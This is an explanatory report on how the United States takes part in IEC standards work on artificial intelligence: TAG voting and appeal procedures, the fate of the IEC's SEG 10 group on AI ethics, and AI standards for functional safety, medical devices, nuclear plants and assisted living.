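# The US National Committee of the IEC and Artificial Intelligence

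## How the United States takes part in the IEC

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) is a Geneva-based organisation that writes standards for electrical and electronic technology. It was not established by treaty. Its members are national committees, one per country, with one vote each. A standard is a document that sets requirements or test methods, such as a limit on how much current may leak from a kettle. Following a standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it. The IEC also runs systems for conformity assessment, the testing and certification that manufacturers use to show that their products meet a standard.

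The American member of the IEC is the US National Committee (USNC), a committee of the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). ANSI is a private non-profit corporation that coordinates voluntary standards work in the United States. Federal agencies take part in the USNC alongside manufacturers, testing laboratories, trade associations, professional societies, retailers, academics and consumers.

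General standards for artificial intelligence (AI) come from JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee that the IEC shares with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). The IEC's own committees, such as those on medical equipment or household appliances, deal with AI in the products they cover. Different American groups handle these two kinds of work.

### The USNC and its committees

Under USNC/IEC's *Statutes and Rules of Procedure of the United States National Committee* (2026), the USNC Council governs the committee on ANSI's behalf. It recommends the budget, settles disputes and oversees the Technical Management Committee (TMC), which looks after standards work, and the Conformity Assessment Policy Coordinating Committee (CAPCC), which looks after testing and certification. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the USNC's newsletter, USNC Current, calls all three "policy committees",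 but in the statutes the term covers only the TMC and the CAPCC.

The TMC and the CAPCC correspond to two boards of the IEC. The Standardization Management Board (SMB) sets up and closes technical committees, approves their scopes and decides which country runs the secretariat of each. The Conformity Assessment Board (CAB) oversees the certification systems. The USNC/IEC's *Statutes of the United States National Committee* (2018), since superseded, describes the TMC as the "mirror committee" of the SMB and the CAPCC as that of the CAB. The USNC's Vice President – Technical chairs the TMC and, once the IEC has completed its election, sits on the SMB. The Vice President – Conformity Assessment chairs the CAPCC and sits on the CAB. The person who presents the US position on either board has therefore normally chaired the committee that prepared it.

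Most of the work happens a level below, in the Technical Advisory Groups (TAGs). For each IEC committee the United States joins, the TMC designates a TAG of American experts, who prepare the US vote and comments. The TMC also approves the group's Technical Advisor and its administrator, the organisation that distributes documents and collects replies. The USNC runs more than 170 TAGs with over 2,500 experts, according to an article by Mohsen Seifi of the standards developer ASTM International in USNC Current's *U.S. Standards Strategy* (2026).

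The USNC pays for its own secretariat and little else. TAGs, their administrators and the industries concerned must pay for meetings, travel and staff time. Seifi cites an estimate from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, that deep engagement in a single international standards body can cost about $300,000 per engineer per year. A fund now covers TAG fees for consumer participants, but these are a small part of that cost. The procedures allow any interested American party to take part, but in practice the US position on a draft is likely to favour organisations that can spare an engineer.

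### How a TAG arrives at a vote

Each TAG follows the USNC's model procedures or comparable ones that the TMC has approved, and the details vary. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) administers the TAG for TC 100, the IEC committee on audio, video and multimedia equipment. In a letter to the TAG's members, CTA (2024) set the quorum for both meetings and ballots at half of the eligible voters. New members may vote immediately but lose the right if they miss three meetings in a row.

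The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI) also administers TAGs. Under its procedures, *UNSC/IEC TAGs*, the TAG's secretary gathers comments on IEC documents and sends the American position or vote to the USNC General Secretary, an ANSI employee. The procedures also let five members of a TAG force a ballot by petition, or a majority of members if the group is very small.

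A member who loses inside the TAG must first use the TAG's own appeal process. The case can then go to the TMC, the USNC Council and finally the ANSI Appeals Board. An appellant has 21 days to file with the TMC and the other side has 21 days to answer, so six weeks can pass before any hearing, as long as the IEC's whole voting period for a final draft. Meanwhile the disputed decision stands unless the appeals panel suspends it, and a request for suspension takes two weeks of written statements followed by a ballot. A full appeal will therefore usually end too late to affect the vote that prompted it, though it can still change how the TAG acts next time.

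### From proposal to published standard

The IEC and ISO used to work from a shared rulebook with separate supplements for ISO, the IEC and JTC 1. Marco Rossi, a director at ISO, told ISO's members in a letter, *Upcoming Publication of a Single Aligned Edition of the ISO/IEC Directives* (Rossi, 2026), that a single edition would replace these documents. The new edition appeared on 1 July 2026 and has been in force since 5 October 2026. It is the two organisations' first single set of procedures for technical work.

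Under these Directives (ISO/IEC, 2026), a country chooses its status in each committee separately. A P-member (participating member) must vote and contribute to meetings, while an O-member (observer) receives documents and may comment. A P-member that fails to vote on a formal ballot gets a reminder, and it becomes an observer if it doesn't give a satisfactory answer within four weeks. A TAG that ignores a ballot therefore puts P-member status at risk, even if the draft interests none of its members. An abstention is enough to keep the status.

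A draft passes through these stages:

| Stage | What circulates | Time allowed | What leaves the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | 12 weeks, sometimes 8 | A vote, and the names of experts |
| Preparatory | Working draft, inside a working group | No fixed period | Experts' contributions, no vote |
| Committee | Committee draft | 8 to 16 weeks | Comments |
| Enquiry | Committee draft for vote | 12 weeks | A vote, with comments |
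| Approval | Final draft International Standard | 6 weeks | A vote, with comments |
| Publication | The finished standard | 6 weeks | Nothing further |

Subjects that are not yet mature enough for a standard can first go through an optional preliminary stage. An item at this stage lapses if it does not become a formal proposal within 24 months.

A national committee can propose a standard, as can the secretariat of the relevant technical committee, another technical committee or the Standardization Management Board (SMB), among others. When a proposal comes from the United States, members of the US technical advisory group (TAG) develop it, find a project leader and supply a first draft or at least an outline. When it comes from elsewhere, the TAG decides whether it wants the standard and whom it would send to help write it. To approve a proposal, at least two-thirds of the participating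 members (P-members) voting must be in favour. At least five of those in favour must also nominate experts if the committee has 17 or more P-members, or at least four if it has fewer. A "no" vote without a written justification does not count.

In the preparatory stage, a working group of experts writes the text. The TAG supplies American experts but does not instruct them as delegates, because working group members act in a personal capacity. Michelle Andersen, Technical Advisor of the TAG for household appliances, writes in USNC Current that they represent their own professional judgment and, where applicable, their employer's interests. She urges companies to join at this stage, while requirements are still flexible. There is no US vote to appeal at this stage, but the TAG can raise objections to the next draft.

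At the committee stage, the committee draft goes to all members for comment, and the TAG assembles the American comments into one set. Disputes over what to include can be appealed from the TAG to the TMC. The international committee's chair judges whether there is consensus, which the Directives define as general agreement without sustained opposition on substantial issues from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee's leaders must try in good faith to resolve sustained opposition, but may proceed if they fail. If two P-members object to the secretariat's plan for the draft, they can force a discussion at a meeting, so the United States needs only one ally to slow the process at this stage. The chair may also skip the committee stage, in which case a TAG that had saved its objections for it would first be heard at the enquiry vote.

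**Enquiry stage.** The TAG now decides whether to vote yes, vote no or abstain. All national committees may vote, whatever their status in the committee. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The second condition is often harder to meet. Suppose 24 P-members vote and nobody else does. If 17 are in favour and 7 against, the draft has its two-thirds majority but fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against. To block the draft in this case, the United States would need six other countries to vote no. The rules forbid a "yes" that depends on changes, so a TAG that finds the draft unacceptable must vote no and give technical reasons. Abstentions and negative votes without technical comments are not counted.

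**Approval and publication.** A draft that passes the enquiry and needs no technical changes is published directly. Otherwise, the national committees vote once more, under the same two tests, on a final draft whose technical content can no longer be changed. The TAG can still recommend a "no" vote, but if the draft passes, the TAG's comments are held until the next revision. The IEC then corrects any errors and publishes the document within six weeks. A project that has not reached the approval stage after 36 months ends automatically unless the committee obtains its one extension of up to a year.

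### Two American cases

The appliance TAG's work on IEC 60335-1, which contains the general safety requirements for household appliances, shows the process working in the United States' favour. A proposal during one revision would have removed the standard's provisions for "Class 0" appliances, which rely on basic insulation alone and have no earth connection. These appliances are common in the United States and other places with lower supply voltages. As Andersen tells it in USNC Current, the TAG worked with other national committees to argue that an international standard has to suit all regions, several countries came to agree, and the provisions stayed. Andersen is the TAG's Technical Advisor and was writing to recruit members. She gives no vote count, so it is unclear how close the decision was, but the United States needed support from other countries because it could not have kept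 the provisions with its vote alone.

Requests to set up a new committee go to the SMB. The US National Committee proposed a project committee on electronic labelling, which lets a product show required information on a screen instead of a printed plate. The SMB creates project committees to write a single document outside the scope of existing committees. In June 2024 the SMB agreed that the subject mattered but did not send the proposal to a vote. IEC's *Decisions and report from SMB meeting 180* (2024) records that the SMB asked for a review by a coordination group and a webinar with the committees likely to be affected, including those for batteries, appliances and medical equipment. The US committee was to consider the replies before the final proposal went to the national committees.

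This was a delay, not a refusal, and there is little sign that the board singled out the United States. At the same meeting, the board told the Chinese committee, which wanted a new technical committee on sensors for power systems, that its plan overlapped with at least five existing committees and that it should talk to them first. A country that wants a new IEC body has to satisfy the committees that do related work as well as the other countries, and many committees do work related to AI.

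### The line between SC 42 and the IEC's own committees

The USNC handles American participation in the IEC, and separate US TAGs under ANSI deal with ISO's committees. JTC 1 belongs to both ISO and the IEC, so it needs its own rule. Each country has one vote and one delegation there, and if two bodies from the same country want to take part, one of them must take charge of comments and votes. INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, runs the American group for SC 42. JTC 1's last separate rulebook, ISO/IEC (2024), lists the committee's secretariat at ANSI's New York office.

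An American company would therefore take its views on how to define an AI system to INCITS, and its views on how to test a learning function in a washing machine to the USNC's appliance TAG. More of the AI work goes through INCITS, since USNC Current calls SC 42 the primary international venue for AI standards.

The USNC also has a TAG for another joint committee, JTC 3 on quantum technologies, so joint status alone does not decide who is in charge. Coordination between the American groups does not seem automatic either. Kevin Clark, a member of the JTC 3 group, describes in the same issue an "informal initiative" to connect it with the JTC 1 group through a pair of elected representatives. Under the statutes, the USNC Council is to coordinate with ANSI's council for ISO matters "as appropriate".

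### Standardization Evaluation Groups

When it is unclear which committee should handle a new subject, or whether the subject needs a standard at all, the SMB can create a Standardization Evaluation Group (SEG). This temporary group normally lasts 18 to 24 months and is open to experts from inside and outside the standards community. A national committee, the SMB itself or the IEC's Secretary-General may propose one. Under the ISO/IEC rules, a SEG's main task is to assess whether new standards work is needed by examining market demand, regulation, related work elsewhere and gaps in existing standards.

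An SEG may not write standards, technical specifications or technical reports. It produces a report of recommendations to the SMB, including minority views, and perhaps a brochure or a web page. The report can contain a proposed work programme and a roadmap. What it leads to is for the SMB to settle, and the possibilities include:

- a systems committee, for a subject that cuts across several technical committees;
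- a new technical committee, if two-thirds of the national committees voting agree and at least five of those in favour intend to take an active part;
- new work for an existing committee;
- an advisory group to the SMB;
- no new body or project at all.

The usual process for forming a US position hardly applies inside an SEG. Experts answer an open call and register themselves, the national committee only receives notice of new members, and the group takes no votes. Americans in an SEG contribute as individuals. The United States participates as a country when the group's report reaches the SMB, where the US member takes the position that the TMC has prepared. A group's recommendations can also fail at the SMB, as the main proposal of SEG 10, the group on AI ethics, did in 2021.

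## The IEC's group on AI ethics, 2019 to 2021

The SMB set up SEG 10, Ethics in Autonomous and Artificial Intelligence Applications, in March 2019. It gave the group four tasks:

- to identify ethical issues and societal concerns that bear on the IEC's technical work;
- to make recommendations to the SMB;
- to develop guidelines on the ethics of autonomous and AI applications that any IEC committee could use;
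- to keep work on the subject consistent across committees.

SEG 10 had two working groups, the first on societal and ethical foundations and the second on specific ethical requirements. It later proposed a permanent body, perhaps because a temporary group can identify issues and make recommendations, but keeping committees consistent is ongoing work.

In September 2019 ANSI published the USNC's call for American participants. The USNC sought people from outside the usual standards community, including philosophers, social scientists, academics, regulators and end users, as well as specialists in information technology and industrial control. They could join a working group or send in information about work on ethics in the United States. The next meeting was only a month away, in Shanghai, and the USNC does not normally pay for travel, so anyone without a sponsor would have struggled to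 attend. The call did not set out an American view on what the group should recommend.

### The survey of IEC committees

In 2020 SEG 10 sent a questionnaire to more than 200 IEC committees. Kenneth Wacks, a consultant on home automation who chairs an international working group in that field, reproduces part of it in ASHB's *Ethical Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), an article for a smart-building association. The questionnaire began from the premise that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust, and then listed seven requirements:

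1. human agency and oversight;
2. technical robustness and safety;
3. respect for privacy, and the quality and integrity of data;
4. transparency;
5. non-discrimination and fairness;
6. societal and environmental wellbeing;
7. accountability.

The passage that Wacks reproduces does not credit a source, but its list of seven requirements is European. In April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the European Commission, published ethics guidelines with the same requirements in the same order. The guidelines also describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. A later IEC document on assisted living, *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023), cites the expert group's principles as an example of existing work that it supplements.

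A list like this is only a starting point for a committee that writes product standards. A laboratory can test whether a heater switches itself off when it overheats, but it has no agreed way to test whether the heater's software contributes to societal wellbeing. Someone would first have to define societal wellbeing for a heater. SEG 10's task of writing guidelines for committees addressed this gap.

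### A reply from three experts

Wacks also prints the reply that he sent with Linda Zeger and Timothy Schoechle. They signed it as convenor, expert and secretary of the working group on the Home Electronic System, a family of more than 50 standards for smart homes and building automation. The working group belongs to a subcommittee of JTC 1, and its members act in a personal capacity, so the letter is the opinion of three specialists and not a US position. No US TAG appears to have voted on it.

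Zeger, Wacks and Schoechle describe three kinds of risk. Poor or insufficient data can make an algorithm inaccurate or biased. Collecting and processing the data uses energy, money and staff time, in amounts that may be small for one home but large across many. And a system may behave in ways its designers did not intend, because of hidden errors, bad design, misuse or an attack. In the letter, they apply this last risk to energy management, where the standards are meant to cut emissions. A faulty or compromised system could instead raise emissions and bills, and might even affect electrical safety or grid stability.

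They are less certain about transparency. They want performance measures designed for each use and published with their limits, and they think openness about the underlying model is clearly important when an algorithm makes financial, medical or legal decisions about individuals. But they point out that opaque algorithms sometimes perform better, and that a company forecasting energy demand may have a legitimate reason to keep its model private. Reverse engineering is similarly difficult because researchers have used it to expose bias, but a competitor could use it to steal. The letter leaves open where the limits should be.

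It also asks why homes need autonomous systems at all and whose interests they would serve. It warns that such systems may escape the control of their creators and of society, and cites *Frankenstein* in a footnote.

The letter's points about electrical safety, grid stability and energy use could be used in an IEC standard, since IEC committees are familiar with these subjects. SEG 10 later made a recommendation on the environmental sustainability of AI, although there is no evidence that the letter prompted it. It is much harder to write a requirement about whether a product should exist, and the IEC's certification board would soon face a version of that question.

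### The recommendations and the SMB's decisions

SEG 10's report came out in early May 2021, and the International Society of Automation (ISA) summarised it for its members. SEG 10's main recommendation was a permanent ethics committee, which it called the Advisory Committee on Ethics in Standards (ACES). ISA expected ACES to begin with a guide to help standards writers identify ethical concerns and reduce the risks from AI and autonomous systems.

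The SMB considered the report at two meetings. The table combines the outcomes listed in IEC's *Decisions taken at SMB meeting 171* (2021) and *Decisions taken at SMB meeting 172* (2021).

| Recommendation | July 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Create ACES | Sent back for a revised scope | Not approved |
| Add a standard for ethical risk assessment to the existing safety standards | Not approved | No further decision |
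| Characterise the environmental sustainability of AI systems | Referred to four other bodies | No further decision |
| Additional recommendations for JTC 1 | SEG 10 asked to explain "digital sovereignty" and "overlapping jurisdictions" | No further decision |

In July the SMB wanted the scope of ACES to extend beyond autonomous and AI applications, include collaboration with ISO, and reflect comments from SMB members, JTC 1 and the IEC's Advisory Committee on Safety (ACOS). The request for a broader scope is puzzling, because ISA had already described ACES as a committee for ethics in all IEC work. The formal scope may have been narrower than ISA's summary. The SMB also asked the IEC's central office to find out whether technical committees were interested in ACES and ready to take part, which the survey of 2020 had evidently not settled.

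SEG 10 also proposed a standard for ethical risk assessment. It would have been comparable to the risk assessment that is routine in product safety, where a manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and reduces the risks that are too high. The SMB's members rejected the proposal, and the board did not ask for a revised version.

No one made a firm commitment on the other two items. The SMB sent the environmental item to its advisory committee on environmental aspects, to TC 111 (which handles environmental standards for electrical products), and to two subcommittees of JTC 1, SC 39 and SC 42, but set no deadline. It planned to pass the recommendations on "digital sovereignty" and "overlapping jurisdictions" to JTC 1 once SEG 10 had explained the terms. The October decisions do not mention an explanation or a referral.

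SEG 10 submitted a new scope for ACES, but in October the SMB's members did not approve it. The board decided not to create an advisory committee "at this point in time" and disbanded SEG 10. This left the guide for standards writers without the body that was supposed to produce it. SEG 10 had lasted about two and a half years, somewhat longer than is usual for an SEG.

The wider scope that the SMB had requested may have reduced support for ACES. A committee on ethics in standards could have concerned every committee, not only those that deal with AI.

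### The exchange with the Conformity Assessment Board

When the SMB closed SEG 10, it promised to seek alignment with the CAB on ethics, possibly through a joint task force, and to return to the subject in June 2022.

In November 2020 the IECEE, the IEC's certification system for electrical equipment, raised with the CAB the problem of "ethically questionable products" and the legal liability they might bring. IEC's *List of decisions from CAB meeting 48* (2020) gives no example of such a product. The board asked its staff to define the term and identify the legal and reputational risks, and suggested looking for guidance from the United Nations, the World Health Organization and certification companies' internal rules. In June 2021 the CAB's liaison to ACOS passed on a recommendation that the board consider a position paper on ethical topics. According to IEC's *List of decisions from CAB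 web-meeting 49* (2021), the CAB preferred to wait for the outcome of its existing work.

The CAB met in Dubai on 2 and 3 October 2021, the same two days as the SMB meeting that ended SEG 10, and rejected both recommendations before it. IEC's *List of decisions from CAB hybrid-meeting 50* (2021) states that judging the ethics of IEC standards, or of products certified against them, was not the CAB's prerogative. Fredrik Wennersten, attending his last meeting as a CAB member, wrote in an account published by his employer, the testing company Intertek (2021), that the main question was whether to advise the certification systems on how to interpret the word "ethical". He recalled that the board confirmed its earlier view after a long discussion.

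The CAB reasoned that every published IEC standard had already passed an approval process that included ethical grounds. This made the standards side of the IEC responsible for ethics, where the SMB had just declined to create a body for it. The approval process is also poorly suited to handling ethical objections, because a negative vote needs technical reasons. A national committee with a purely ethical objection might have its vote discarded.

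The SMB's decision referred to the CAB's discussion as still to come, so SMB members may not have known the result when they chose to seek alignment. By the end of the weekend, the CAB had decided little that the SMB could align with. IEC's *List of decisions from CAB hybrid-meeting 51* (2022) contains no item on ethics and no joint task force on the subject, although the CAB created a group at that meeting to follow digital technologies, including AI.

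The SMB's published decisions do not show that it kept its second promise. IEC's *Decisions taken at SMB meeting 174* (2022) has no item on ethics, although the subject was due to return at that meeting, in June. IEC's *Decisions taken at SMB meeting 173* (2022), which covers the previous meeting, has none either, and its closest subject is guidance on inclusive terminology. Ethics is also absent from IEC's *Decisions and report from SMB meeting 176* (2023), for February 2023. The secretariats of the two boards may have discussed the matter informally, but any such discussion led to no decision at these meetings.

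### A second chance for transport

SEG 11, on sustainable transport, also lost a vote in October 2021, when the SMB's members did not approve its proposal for a systems committee on the integration of transport and energy. The board then extended the group's life and told it to work with existing committees on other solutions. It asked four technical committees to report on their related activities and had SEG 11's report published. The decision on SEG 10 contains no instruction to publish that group's report.

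Four months later SEG 11 proposed another systems committee, this time on sustainable electrified transport. Although the SMB had refused the earlier version and asked for something else, it approved this revised one and sent it to the national committees for their approval. It also asked the new committee to deal with comments about overlap.

The SMB let SEG 10 rework ACES between July and October, so SEG 10 and SEG 11 each made two proposals. But SEG 11 had some advantages. It could point to a growing market for electric transport in its second proposal, and the four committees that the SMB consulted already worked in the area. SEG 10 had no comparable market to point to for an advisory committee on ethics, and the SMB could treat the CAB's parallel discussion as a reason to wait. These differences probably mattered, but the SMB did not explain either decision.

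### How the United States voted

There is no public evidence of how the United States voted on SEG 10's recommendations. The SMB's lists for July and October 2021 give neither reasons nor votes by country. Both are also missing for SEG 11's failed proposal, so the omission is not specific to SEG 10. The USNC's call for participants shows that it wanted Americans in the group, but not whether it supported a permanent committee.

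The SMB has sometimes published more. In February 2023 it voted on whether to send the national committees a British proposal for a joint ISO and IEC committee on quantum technologies. Five members voted in favour and ten against, and the IEC report of that meeting prints each member's vote and the comments of most members. The United States voted no. It wanted the SMB to first consider the final report of the evaluation group on quantum technologies and a separate study of how joint committees should be organised.

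The same report cites a rule that SMB decisions taken by correspondence need two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. The phrase "had not been approved" in the 2021 lists suggests that members had voted on SEG 10's proposals before the meetings. If the two-thirds rule applied then and 15 members voted, as they did on quantum technologies, six votes against would have stopped ACES even with nine countries in favour. The United States could have been on either side.

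## How IEC sector committees deal with AI

After the SMB declined to create a permanent ethics committee, the committees that write standards for particular products remained responsible for AI in those products. Many of their safety standards assume that a designer can state in advance what the equipment will do. For example, a relief valve should open at a given pressure, and a laboratory can test whether it does. A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training data, so nobody has written down most of what it will do.

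The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) explains why this makes testing difficult. The choice of training data replaces the written specification, so a tester cannot trace each behaviour back to a requirement. In ordinary software, engineers usually add a safeguard for each risk and test it on its own. This is harder with a learned model, because extra training data meant to reduce one risk can change how the model deals with another. Many established software tests also rely on the program's structure matching that of the problem, and in most learned models it does not.

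Performance can also change after installation. A model trained on older data may become less accurate as conditions around the product change. If the model keeps learning in use, it comes to differ from the version the laboratory tested.

SC 42 can describe these problems in general terms but cannot settle them for every product. TR 5469 leaves the choice of safety properties to each application. Testing for missed tumours, for instance, requires quite different data from testing whether a robot fails to stop, and the people who know which cases matter sit on different committees.

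### Industrial functional safety

SC 65A is the IEC subcommittee for functional safety, the part of safety that depends on control and protection systems working correctly. A system that stops a robot arm when someone comes too close performs a safety function. The basic standard in this field, IEC 61508, applies to all kinds of industry. According to Mariani (2023), in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, it covers hardware and software, sets out a safety life cycle and treats failure in terms of probability. He also points out that engineers had little guidance on using AI in safety functions. According to TR 5469, the mature functional safety standards did not deal with AI, and some explicitly prohibited it.

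SC 42 prepared TR 5469 in collaboration with SC 65A and published it in January 2024. The report gives an example of a classification scheme based on how the AI is used and whether known methods can make it safe enough. The scheme has six usage levels, which the table applies to the robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, with automated decisions possible | A model decides when to stop the robot |
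| A2 | Part of the safety system, without automated decisions | A model checks whether the safety camera is dirty |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the stopping software |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that cannot decide automatically | An AI tool helps to write the camera check |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A model plans the robot's movements and so affects how often it must stop |
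| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A separate model predicts when the motor needs servicing |

The answer to the second question places the technology in one of three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology under existing functional safety standards. Those standards are not enough for Class II, but additional methods can cover what they miss. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. One component can contain technology from more than one class. For example, the software libraries underneath a neural network may be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III.

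At Levels A1 to C, a Class II component needs an additional set of requirements, and TR 5469 identifies no suitable set for Class III. At Level D, the existing standards are enough for any class because the AI cannot affect the safety function. The scheme allows a model to keep learning during use only at Level D, so a model that stops the robot would have to be fully trained before installation.

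The boundary between Classes II and III matters most for a manufacturer with a neural network, and it depends on the state of the art. A model in Class III today could move to Class II if researchers find a convincing way to test it. Two assessors might also disagree about whether the available methods are good enough.

For Class II models, TR 5469 proposes four checks on the test data. They begin with a hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and how serious it would be. For the robot, the checks might work as follows:

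1. The engineers check that the data include every dangerous situation they have identified, such as a person reaching in from the side.
2. For each situation, they check that the test data cover the reasonable variations, such as different lighting, clothing and posture. They can add simulated examples if real ones are scarce.
3. They check that there are enough test data and that the data are sufficiently diverse. The amount depends partly on how reliably the system has to reduce the risk.
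4. They check that the results stay stable when the input changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant, such as a slight change in brightness. They also keep training data separate from test data, if necessary by giving testing to another team.

A high accuracy score cannot replace these checks, because a model could recognise people in 99.9% of images and still fail whenever someone crouches. Even training on a well-designed data set does not guarantee the intended behaviour.

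When engineers cannot establish reliable correct answers to test against, one option in TR 5469 is to redesign the system so that the AI no longer controls the risk. A conventional light curtain could cut the robot's power regardless of the model's output, which would move the model from Level A1 to Level C. This is often likely to be cheaper, since the manufacturer can certify the light curtain under existing standards.

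Unlike TR 5469, its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will contain requirements. SC 65A circulated its own proposal for the work, and a joint working group of SC 42 and SC 65A is writing the series. It is a Technical Specification, a type of document for subjects not yet ready for a full International Standard. All three parts are titled *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Part 1 contains requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples of application. The earlier single-document project ended in May 2024, but BSI, the British standards body, records no change of scope in Part 3, so the split probably changed only how the material is presented.

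The abstracts of TS 22440 distinguish three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing or checking safety functions. TR 5469 covers the same three uses. The abstracts do not mention the usage levels or classes, so it is unclear whether the final text will keep them. Part 1 is meant to be used with existing functional safety standards, which suggests that IEC 61508 will remain the basis.

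The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) gives a 36-month horizon for publishing the series, followed by discussion of a second edition that might become an International Standard. The plan provides for joint ballots of SC 42, SC 65A and JTC 21, the European committee for AI standards. Another SC 42 group, on health informatics, is investigating whether the series needs healthcare-specific requirements.

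American views can reach TS 22440 through the US group for SC 42, which INCITS runs, and the TAG for SC 65A. ISA runs that TAG, according to ANSI's *USNC Administrative Secretariats and TAG Administrators*, a list from about 2017 that may be out of date in places. The two groups could in principle take different positions on the same draft. SC 42's chair, Wael William Diab, and its committee manager, Heather Benko of ANSI, both come from the American national body. The SC 42 convenor of the joint working group, Riccardo Mariani, comes from the Italian national body.

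### Medical devices

TC 62, the committee for medical equipment, software and systems, is preparing two AI standards. The more advanced one, IEC 63450, *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices*, reached the enquiry stage in 2026. It adds tests for a device's AI component to the software testing that manufacturers already do under IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software. The German standards body DIN (2026) invited public comments on the draft from 24 July to 24 September.

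The main text covers AI that does not use machine learning, "locked" models that no longer change, and models that learn under the manufacturer's control. An annex adds requirements for models that continue to learn in the field, where the manufacturer has only indirect control. Depending on the model, the tests can take place at several stages of the device's life.

The annex is more permissive than TR 5469, which allows learning during use only when the AI cannot affect a safety function. The two documents do not necessarily conflict, because much medical software supports a doctor's decision rather than acting as an automatic protection system, so TC 62 may have more room to accept a model that changes. But if a device used a continually learning model to shut off a drug pump, the manufacturer would have to reconcile the two approaches.

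The draft has been in development since at least August 2024, when BSI (2024) published an earlier version. The project team had a different title for it, which DIN's *Artificial Intelligence-enabled Medical Devices* gives as "Methods for the Technical Verification and Validation". Verification means checking whether a product meets its specification, and validation means checking whether it meets its users' needs. The present title mentions only testing, perhaps because TC 62's other draft covers part of validation.

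That draft is IEC 63521, *Machine learning-enabled medical device – Performance evaluation process*. It is less advanced. The comment period on the committee draft ended on 22 August 2025, according to IEC's *Machine learning-enabled medical device*. The proposal had been open for comment from August to October 2023, according to BIVDA's *Machine Learning-enabled Medical Device* (2023), a consultation by a British trade association for diagnostics companies.

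BSI's *Machine Learning-enabled Medical Device* describes an evaluation in three parts. Consider software that measures a nodule on a lung scan and estimates the patient's risk of cancer:

- **Scientific validity** concerns the medical basis of the device. The manufacturer would need evidence that the size of a nodule is related to the risk of cancer.
- **Technical performance** concerns the output. The manufacturer would compare the software's measurements with reliable reference measurements.
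- **Clinical performance** concerns the intended patients and setting. The manufacturer would check whether the risk estimates are correct for the people whom doctors will actually examine.

A device can do well on one part and badly on another. For example, the software might measure every nodule accurately and still give misleading estimates for patients much younger than those in the original studies. Manufacturers may also use the process after the device goes on sale to check that it still performs as expected, which would help detect the gradual loss of accuracy that TR 5469 describes.

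A third draft, IEC 63524, is much more specific. CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence enabled Medical Devices* (2025) describes it as a set of methods for testing the algorithms in software that analyses lung images. The tests are "standalone", meaning they measure the performance of the algorithm by itself, not in combination with a radiologist. The European enquiry on the draft ended in December 2025, and European publication is planned for April 2027.

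All these tests depend on data. The standards for testing the models are not finished, but the IEC has already published requirements for the data that manufacturers use to train, test or validate a medical AI model. *Artificial intelligence enabled medical devices* (2025), or PAS 63621, covers this data from planning and acquisition to decommissioning, including labelling, bias, privacy and version tracking. A PAS, or Publicly Available Specification, is a document that the IEC can publish faster than a full standard.

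ISO's *Medical devices* explains how to apply ISO 14971, the general risk management standard for medical devices, to machine learning without changing that standard's requirements. A proposed part of IEC 62366, the usability standard, would similarly explain how to design AI devices that people can use safely. According to BSI, this part would contain no requirements and is not intended for regulatory purposes.

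AAMI's *Operating Procedures for U.S. TAGs to IEC/TC 62, 62A and 62D* confirms that AAMI administers the US TAG for TC 62, so the American vote on IEC 63450 would have come from that group. ANSI's older list also shows AAMI running the international secretariats of two subcommittees, SC 62A (common aspects of medical equipment) and SC 62D (electromedical equipment). Those secretariats would not have managed IEC 63450 or IEC 63521, which belong to the parent committee.

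### Nuclear plants

SC 45A, which deals with instrumentation, control and electrical power systems in nuclear facilities, is at an earlier stage. Its document on AI is a technical report published in May 2023, IEC TR 63468, *Nuclear facilities – Instrumentation and control, and electrical power systems – Artificial Intelligence applications*. The report introduces the basics of AI and identifies proven or potential uses in nuclear facilities. One of its stated aims is to encourage adoption.

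The report also proposes a structure for a series of SC 45A standards on AI. It recommends creating a new working group to write and coordinate them, because the subject spans the committee's existing areas. It is unclear whether SC 45A has acted on either proposal.

One reason to begin with a report was that the regulatory framework for nuclear facilities and some technical aspects of AI are still evolving, as BSI's *Nuclear facilities* notes. A standard written too early might conflict with later rules, and a plant operator is unlikely to install a system that its regulator has no established way to assess. Until a standard is published, though, early users have no agreed requirements to work from.

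IEEE, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, administered the US TAG for SC 45A when ANSI compiled its list.

### Assisted living

Active assisted living (AAL) is technology that helps older or disabled people live independently, such as a sensor that detects a fall and calls for help. A systems committee, SyC AAL, is responsible for this field. On 15 September 2023, nearly two years after the SMB closed SEG 10, the IEC published SRD 63416, *Ethical considerations of artificial intelligence (AI)*, which deals with AI in AAL. An SRD, or Systems Reference Deliverable, is a type of document that systems committees produce.

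The document starts from existing principles, including those of the World Health Organization, the OECD and the European Commission's expert group. It assesses whether they are sufficient for assisted living and for the people who receive care, and adds considerations specific to the field.

General principles can be hard to apply in this setting. For example, most frameworks call for users to understand and agree to how a system collects their data. A person with dementia may be unable to do so, while relatives may want a camera in the home for the person's safety. The person receiving care, the family and the care provider can all have different interests in the same device.

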